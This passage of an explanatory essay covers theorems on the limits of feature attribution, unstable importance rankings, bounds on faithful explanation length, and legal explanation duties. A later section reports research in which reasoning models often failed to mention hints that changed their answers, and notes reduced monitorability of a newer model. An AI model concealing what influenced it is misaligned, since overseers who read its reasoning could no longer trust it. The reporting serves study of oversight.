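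The main step is to show that a model can combine any behaviour near the applicant with any score. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have identical scores. The rule answers "rising" with the same probability r for both, so it is right with probability r about the rising model and 1 − r about the falling one.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes some that behave as required near the applicant and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such models. This assumption matters because a user who knew that the model was a straight line could calculate its slope from the score, since 20 points over 20,000 of income is one point per thousand. The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of inputs the user is asking about.

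This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might never produce the falling model. But the scores can also mislead on average, even when the models are simple. For example, if the models are curves ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, then at x = 1 the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

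Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could identify which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

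The sender can also choose the baseline. Under the falling model, income scores +20 points if the lender compares the applicant with someone earning 20,000 and −10 if it compares them with someone earning 35,000. Both figures are correct, so a lender with a stake in how the applicant reacts could pick whichever suited it.

### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the chance of approval never changes by more than 2 points per thousand of income. Two extra runs, at incomes of 36,000 and 44,000, are then enough to distinguish a model that is flat between 35,000 and 45,000 from one that moves by 5 points or more somewhere in that range. Any such movement would still be visible at one of the two incomes, because the chance cannot return to 50% quickly enough.

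The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues give an example in which about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. A lender can do that many runs, but the same approach could not check every combination of thousands of pixels.

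Others would change the scores themselves. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the usual requirements are too restrictive. They consider methods that are linear, satisfy additive completeness for a fixed baseline, and give zero to any input that never affects the output. For a nearly linear model, all such methods that also respond smoothly to changes in the model give almost the same scores, which are roughly the slope for each input times that input's distance from the baseline. The paper keeps linearity, drops additive completeness, and builds scores for complicated models from scores for very simple ones.

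In one version, an input's score is the model's average output when that input is held at its actual value and the others vary. This version avoids the premise of the impossibility theorem, but it does not solve the applicant's problem, because with income as the only input, the score is 50% under all three models in the table.

### Rankings that change with retraining

People also use attributions to rank inputs by importance. In lending data, income and the ratio of debt to income tend to move together, so a model can rely mainly on either and predict about equally well. Which one it relies on may depend on the random numbers used in training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three requirements on a ranking:

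- Faithful: it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- Stable: it stays the same when the developer retrains the model.
- Total: it puts one of every two inputs above the other, without ties. (Caraker and colleagues call this "complete", but it is unrelated to additive completeness or full disclosure.)

Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces a model that relies more on the debt ratio. A total ranking must place one of these features above the other. If the ranking is stable, it uses the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

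The proof needs two such models, which exist if the inputs play interchangeable roles in the data and the developer's class of models allows them to be swapped. Swapping the inputs in a model that favours one then gives another model that predicts equally well and favours the other. If the training method also treats the inputs alike, and exact ties don't occur, two training runs favour different inputs half the time. Caraker and colleagues observed this 48% of the time in breast cancer data.

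They also present this as a consequence of correlation in general, which is too strong. If repayment depended only on income, and the debt ratio was merely correlated with income, well-trained models would keep ranking income first. But unstable rankings are common. Caraker and colleagues found them in 68% of 77 public datasets.

How far a model favours one of two correlated inputs depends on how it was built. In gradient boosting, each decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so once one input has been used, the other has less left to explain. An idealised formula puts the ratio between the two inputs' attributions at 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but Caraker and colleagues measured ratios from 1.3 to 2.5 by counting how often the trees used each input. In a random forest, where the trees are trained independently, the ratio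 approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

One way around the impossibility is to allow ties. Caraker and colleagues train many models, at least 25 by their recommendation, and average their attributions. Interchangeable inputs then come out nearly equal, and the developer reports a tie. If two inputs do differ, the number of models needed to rank them reliably is about 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the gap between their average attributions and σ measures how much the gap varies between training runs. If the gap is one-fifth of σ, ranking them would take 68 models.

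The average describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, but the lender's model may differ. If it relies on income alone, an explanation that gives income and debt equal importance is unfaithful to it. A lender who must explain a particular model can instead give up stability and rank the inputs by how much that model relies on them.

### Explaining the whole model

Suzuki and Wang ask how long an explanation must be if it captures a model's behaviour exactly. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to input x. Their theorem connects three quantities, all measured in bits:

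- The log-perplexity, −log₂ Q(y | x), measures how much the right answer surprises the model. It is 0 if the model was certain of that answer and 10 if the model gave it a probability of 1 in 1,024.
- The conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. It is low for a thousand zeros and high for a thousand digits with no pattern.
- E is the length of a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on x. This is a text from which a fixed program, the interpreter, can calculate the probability of every possible answer as precisely as one likes.

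For every model, input and answer,

−log₂ Q(y | x) + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y | x) − k,

where k is a constant that doesn't depend on any of the three. The same holds on average over the questions and right answers that the model meets, which Suzuki and Wang call its environment. They conclude that four things cannot go together: a complex environment, good performance, complete faithfulness and an explanation short enough to understand.

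The proof uses the explanation to compress the answer. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate Q and use it to assign shorter codes to more likely answers. The right answer, y, then needs a code of about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoding program together produce y from x, so the shortest program that does this cannot be longer than their combined length.

Suppose the right answer is a 1,000-bit string with no pattern, and a model gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The model's log-perplexity is then 100 bits. Ignoring k, the explanation must contain at least 880 bits, or about 126 characters at 7 bits each. The next table compares three environments in which each answer is 1,000 bits long and the model performs as well as possible.

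| Right answer | Complexity | Log-perplexity | Minimum explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patternless string every time | 1,000 | 0 | 980 |
| 1,000 new coin tosses each time | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 zeros | Near 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin tosses are as complex as the patternless string, but one sentence, "every string is equally likely", completely explains the best model. A complex environment therefore doesn't always require a long explanation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their bound wouldn't constrain explanation length if it used entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answers are, instead of complexity. The theorem does constrain explanation length when the answers are arbitrary but the model can know them.

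### How long an explanation the theorem requires

A program can always produce an answer by storing a copy of it, so C(y | x) can exceed the length of the answer by only a constant. The explanation that the theorem requires for one input is therefore never much longer than the answer. It takes at most about 300 words for a 300-word reply, which anyone who can read the reply can also read, and about one bit for a decision to approve or refuse a loan.

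The constant k weakens the bound further because it includes the length of the interpreter. An interpreter that turns ordinary English into exact probabilities would have to be very large. For explanations written for people, k could easily exceed the complexity of any single answer, and the bound would then place no constraint on the explanation.

Suzuki and Wang extend the result to explanations of a whole model by observing that such an explanation must be about as long as the explanation for any one input. The resulting bound is still no more than the length of a long answer. Treating many questions as one gives a stronger bound. Suppose a model can correctly state the birthdays of a million people. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits to specify, so a text from which a reader could recover every answer must contain the birthdays in some form, which takes about 8.5 million bits, or 1.2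 million characters.

Few people would read a directory of birthdays from beginning to end, but it isn't hard to understand, because a reader can look up the entry she needs. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary for understanding, arguing that people can read and remember only so much. Their argument holds for an explanation that people have to read as a whole, but less so for one they can search.

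Suzuki and Wang also conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will never be completely faithful. The theorem doesn't prove this, though the assumption may be sensible because nobody knows how to write a short, exact account of a large model. The 56 billion bits of weights are one completely faithful explanation, and their size doesn't show how long the shortest one must be. The theorem also doesn't cover almost faithful explanations, which would satisfy most regulators and which Suzuki and Wang leave to future work.

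An explanation can also be faithful under their definition without giving the kind of reasons people usually want. For example, "The model refuses this applicant with probability 0.8 and otherwise approves her" is completely faithful, but it doesn't help her understand why the model does this. Suzuki and Wang point out that if we count the model's internal values as part of its output, a faithful explanation has to account for those too. The bound could then become very large, because the output would include a record of the computation.

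### Reasoning that models write themselves

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this reasoning, but researchers have to measure whether it is faithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

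Both models date from early 2025, and later models may behave differently, though not necessarily better. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. It is a weaker requirement than complete faithfulness, since a text can omit most of a computation and still reveal what a monitor is looking for.

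These are observations about particular systems, and none of the theorems predicts them. A model could disclose in one short sentence that it had followed a hint, so lack of space cannot explain the omission. The attribution theorems concern numerical scores and rankings and don't prevent a model from naming something that influenced it.

The hint experiments detect only influences that the researchers planted. A model's explanation might mention every hint and still omit other influences, so a high score would not show that the model's reasoning was fully disclosed.

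### What a duty to explain requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

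Suzuki and Wang's theorem doesn't prevent an organisation from giving such an explanation, which covers only the main elements of a decision and doesn't need to let the person recalculate the model's probabilities. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is more relevant, because a lender could be wrong if it relied on SHAP to tell an applicant that a higher income would have helped. But the lender can check this by running its model again with a higher income.

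The conflict over rankings arises only if the explanation must also hold for models that the lender did not use. Caraker and colleagues argue that the conflict also matters under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. If retraining can change which input ranks first, they say, naming income as the main reason is a coin flip. The reason may still accurately describe the model that refused the applicant. But if retraining could have changed the reason, the choice of model was partly arbitrary, which the applicant might also want to know.

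Caraker and colleagues think Article 13 of the AI Act already covers unstable rankings. The article requires providers of high-risk systems to disclose known and foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. An unstable ranking would count only if it could lead to such a risk, for example if an auditor used it to check for discrimination and cleared a model that a second training run would have shown to be discriminatory.

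A harder problem for Article 86 is deciding which elements are the main ones. An applicant who plans to apply again needs to know what she could change, while one who thinks the lender made a mistake needs to know which facts it relied on. As with any coarse report, a short explanation that suits one may be of little use to the other. A lender could avoid choosing between them by answering each applicant's questions.
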